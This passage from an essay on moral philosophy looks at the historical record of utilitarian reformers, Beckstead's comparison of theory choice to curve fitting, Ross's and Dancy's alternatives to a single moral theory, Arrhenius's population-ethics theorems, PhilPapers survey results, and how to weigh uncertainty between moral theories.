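Other utilitarians made worse mistakes about women. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, argued that women didn't need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs, in a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*. According to History Ireland's *From ethics to economics*, the economist Francis Edgeworth thought that differences in capacity gave a utilitarian basis for the privileges of men over women and of "civilised above savage". Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Cot (2021)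 quote his advice to be very cautious about counting every man and every woman for one until scientists could measure pleasure.

Edgeworth's mistake shows how much utilitarian advice depends on factual beliefs. If men could enjoy life much more than women, maximizing total welfare might require giving men more. People can also easily bend their beliefs about others' capacities in their own favor. Utilitarians disagreed about empire too. Reason's *The Happiness Philosophers* notes that Bentham opposed its spread by the end of his life. He also supported votes for women. Kant, who was not a utilitarian and had terrible opinions about women, condemned European colonialism in 1795, more than sixty years before Mill defended it.

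Hindsight and selection probably explain part of the pattern. We judge these reformers by values they helped to spread, and we remember them partly because their causes won. James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, attacked Mill's views on liberty and sexual equality in 1873, but people rarely mention him when they praise the utilitarian record. Utilitarians also had allies with different theories. Scarre credits Protestants such as Thomas Clarkson and William Wilberforce with leading the British campaign against slavery, and Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792.

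Bentham's essay is harder to explain away, because he reached a conclusion that went against his own disgust by asking who was being hurt. This is good evidence that we should check whether a supposed wrong harms anyone, but much weaker evidence for the rest of utilitarianism. None of these reforms involved killing an innocent person to save several, or letting trivial benefits outweigh a death, and someone who believed in individual rights could have supported them all.

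### Fitting a curve to moral judgments

In his doctoral thesis, Beckstead (2013) treats choosing a moral theory as a case of fitting a curve to data. Our judgments are the data, and some of them are wrong. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and we measure y as 1, 2, 4 and 4 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the third measurement is too high by one. A cubic curve can pass through all four points, but it predicts that y will be −1 when x is 5. The best straight line, y = 1.1x, misses every point but predicts 5.5, close to the true value of 5. Statisticians say the cubic curve "overfits" the data, because it fits the error as well as the true rule.

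In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers gives an example from Kant. Kant's principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means applies to men and women alike, but he also accepted the husband's superiority in marriage, as most people around him did. Adding an exception for marriage makes the principle fit the judgments of his time better, but makes it a worse guide to what is right. Powers worries that philosophers do something similar when they revise a principle after each new trolley case. She counts 25 such cases in the index of one of Kamm's books.

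Simple rules can fail too, especially outside the range where anyone has tested them. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but only up to a point. Someone who has tested it with one to five kilograms shouldn't assume it will behave the same way at fifty. Adding up welfare might likewise work well for a hospital's budget and badly for a choice between populations of 10 billion and 1,000 billion.

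How much a counterexample should count depends on how often judgments like it are wrong. Suppose Ana is 80% confident in utilitarianism, and then makes a judgment that conflicts with it. Assume that such judgments are right 60% of the time, and that this one is right if utilitarianism is false. Her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

Five independent judgments of this quality would reduce it to 35%. But if all five come from the same bias, the last four add no evidence, and she should stay at 73%.

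Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. One has random errors that average out, so we can find north by taking enough readings. The other always points in the direction the first happened to point on one occasion, so more readings only make us surer of a direction that may be wrong. He thinks many moral errors are like those of the second compass. If so, a dozen versions of the case about headaches and a death are hardly better evidence against utilitarianism than one.

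But a single counterexample can be powerful. If Ana's kind of judgment were right 95% of the time, her confidence should fall from 80% to 17%. Beckstead thinks a counterexample is especially strong if it reveals an implication that a theory's supporters never intended, differs from the cases they had considered, and concerns something ordinary that people have firm opinions about. His example is the average view's implication that adding people in torment can improve a world where others suffer even more. The sheriff's case has at least the last feature, since people have firm opinions about punishing the innocent.

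Beckstead suggests that someone who already values simplicity and then learns how unreliable moral judgments are might move toward act consequentialism. He doesn't say how far they should move, and he thinks judgments about general principles and judgments about cases are both less reliable than most people believe. Simplicity also doesn't single out utilitarianism, because "help the worst-off person" and "do what is best for yourself" are at least as simple.

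Powers thinks simplicity should only break ties between theories that are otherwise equally good. A forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but we have no similar way to check a prediction about whether to turn a trolley. Scientists guard against overfitting by holding back some of their data to test the finished model, but philosophers would struggle to do this because it is unclear which judgments they should hold back. The comparison with curve fitting therefore gives us good reason not to add an exception for every awkward case, but we can't use it to work out which exceptions are real.

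### Doing without a theory

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic moral duties: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Each duty always counts in favor of an act that fulfills it, but other duties can outweigh it. Ross thought it obvious that we shouldn't break a promise just to produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000, though a much larger gain might justify it.

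Ross's list of duties fits ordinary judgments about promises better than utilitarianism does, and it doesn't need a new clause for each case. But Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties against each other. Whatever someone decides in a hard case, they can say that one duty was weightier, so it is difficult to show that they are wrong.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of true moral principles. He argues that a fact can count in favor of an act in one situation, and count for nothing or even against it in another. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to her. If you then discover that she stole it from the library, you have no reason to return it to her at all.

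An obvious reply is that the real principle is to return things to their rightful owners. A particularist will look for exceptions to that too, such as when a gun's owner has become violent. But even if the list of exceptions never ends, someone who won't commit to any principle about promises is hard to rely on, however good her judgment is.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams objected to a different feature of moral theories, their attempt to reduce our many ethical ideas to a few. Words such as "treachery", "cruelty" and "gratitude" both describe what someone did and help us judge it, and we lose much of this content if we ask only what produced more welfare. Williams thought that our main problem today was having too few ethical ideas, whereas theorists suspect that some of the ones we have are prejudices.

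He also denied that we need a theory to expose a prejudice. When a man says that women can't understand politics, we can check whether it is true and ask whether he believes it because it suits him. Much of what the reformers did was like this. Bentham's replies to Montesquieu and Voltaire would work for someone who had never heard of utilitarianism.

If we judge each case separately, we can easily contradict ourselves without noticing. Beckstead describes a study in which people compared two programs that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera. They preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 people to the one in a camp of 250,000, apparently because it would save a larger share of the camp. Or suppose a government spends $10 million for each life it saves on the railways and $1 million for each life it saves on the roads. Each budget may look reasonable on its own, but moving $10 million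 from railways to roads would save ten lives and lose one.

Williams could answer that anyone who compares the two budgets can see the mistake without a theory that covers the rest of morality. That is true, but someone has to make the comparison, and utilitarians are committed to looking for such comparisons. Their method is most useful when a choice affects many strangers in similar ways. It is less useful to someone deciding how to treat a friend who betrayed her, because adding up welfare may miss most of what matters there.

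### When no theory can keep every judgment

Arrhenius's theorems show that some of our most compelling judgments about populations contradict one another, so Beckstead thinks that developing a theory of population ethics should mostly be "damage control". Showing that the total view conflicts with one of these judgments isn't enough to reject it, because every rival must also reject something that seems compelling.

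If five claims can't all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%. Nobody can consistently be 95% sure of each, because five 5% chances of being false add up to only 25%. Someone equally confident in all five could be at most 80% sure of any of them.

But we can consistently be more confident in some of the five conditions than in others. A person could be 99% sure of four of them, as long as she was at most 4% sure of the last. So some theories can be better than others, even though every theory violates some condition. One may go wrong only in a far-fetched case about billions of lives, while another implies that we improve the world by adding people in torment. To decide which violation is worse, we still need the same kind of judgment that we were using before.

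The theorems also apply only to the judgments they mention. A utilitarian can cite Arrhenius to answer a critic who brings up lives barely worth living, but not to excuse framing an innocent man. The sheriff's choice doesn't depend on the value of creating extra people, and a ban on framing the innocent is consistent with any ranking of populations. Utilitarians who think such a ban leads to contradictions elsewhere have to show that separately, as Kowalczyk tries to do with the suitcases.

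### Dividing one's confidence

Philosophers disagree about nearly all of this. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The table gives some of the figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Respondents could accept or lean toward more than one answer, and the last column counts only those who chose a single answer. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do, and generalists oppose particularists.

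| Question and number of respondents | Answer | Everyone who chose it | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics (1,741) | Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| | Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| | Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Moral principles (984) | Generalism | 55% | 53% |
| | Particularism | 34% | 32% |
| Switch case (1,736) | Turn the trolley | 63% | 63% |
| | Don't turn it | 13% | 13% |
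| Footbridge case (1,740) | Push the man | 22% | 22% |
| | Don't push him | 56% | 56% |

Since utilitarianism is only one kind of consequentialism, these figures set an upper limit on its support. About 530 respondents favored consequentialism at least partly, but only about 380 would push the man, so at least 150 of them didn't choose to push. Some of those 150 may hold a version that values things besides welfare, or may think that pushing people off bridges would do more harm than good in real life.

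A vote can't settle which theory is true. Philosophers read the same books and may share the same biases, so their 1,785 answers could repeat the same errors. But if so many people who have studied the arguments disagree, it is hard to justify being 95% sure of any one theory.

Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right can score each act under several theories, weight the scores by her confidence in each theory, and choose the act with the highest total. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose the sheriff is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a theory that includes a constraint against punishing the innocent. If he does nothing, the riot will kill five people. Framing one man would save a net four lives, but the second theory counts framing him as being as bad as losing 20 lives. Compared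 with doing nothing, framing him scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −5.6, so the method favors doing nothing.

| Option | Score under utilitarianism | Score under the constraint theory | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the man | 4 | −20 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −5.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the sheriff should do nothing, even though he thinks utilitarianism is more likely to be true. But this conclusion depends on the −20, and it is unclear where that number comes from. If we replace it with −5, the expected score of framing the man becomes +0.4, and the sheriff should frame him. Utilitarians measure outcomes in welfare, but a deontologist who says that framing the man is wrong needn't have any number in mind, let alone one on the same scale.

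MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest adjusting the scales so that each theory's scores have the same spread. With only these two options, the difference between them would be equally large on both theories, so the sheriff would follow the more probable theory and frame the man. We could measure the spread over a wider range of choices, but the answer would depend on which choices we included. An absolute ban is even harder to handle, because if breaking it counts as infinitely bad, the sheriff must obey it even if he is only 1% confident in it, which is another form of fanaticism.

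Sometimes the exact scale doesn't matter. Suppose the sheriff could also move the threatened families out of town overnight, which would save three of the five people and wrong nobody. If this option scores +3 on both theories, its expected score is 3, while framing the man can't have an expected score above 2.4, however little weight the second theory gives injustice. Someone uncertain about morality therefore has a good reason to look for options that do fairly well on every theory she takes seriously.

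Brian Weatherson objects to the whole approach in *Normative Externalism* (2019). He thinks a good person cares about other people's lives and about treating them fairly, rather than about doing whatever turns out to be right. A sheriff who spares an innocent man because of a calculation about moral theories does seem to act for the wrong reason. An uncertain utilitarian could answer, as Railton might, that she should use the calculation to choose her general policies rather than consult it every time someone's life is at stake.

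Moral uncertainty also affects how much to give. Suppose someone is 20% confident in Singer's view that giving to the poor is a duty, and otherwise thinks it is optional. Giving isn't wrong on either view, whereas keeping the money might be, so she has some moral reason to give even though she probably doesn't have to. But the same reasoning favors obeying every strict moral code she can't rule out, including one that forbids contraception or charging interest on loans. She still has to judge how likely each code is to be correct, and how much she should give up for one that is probably false.
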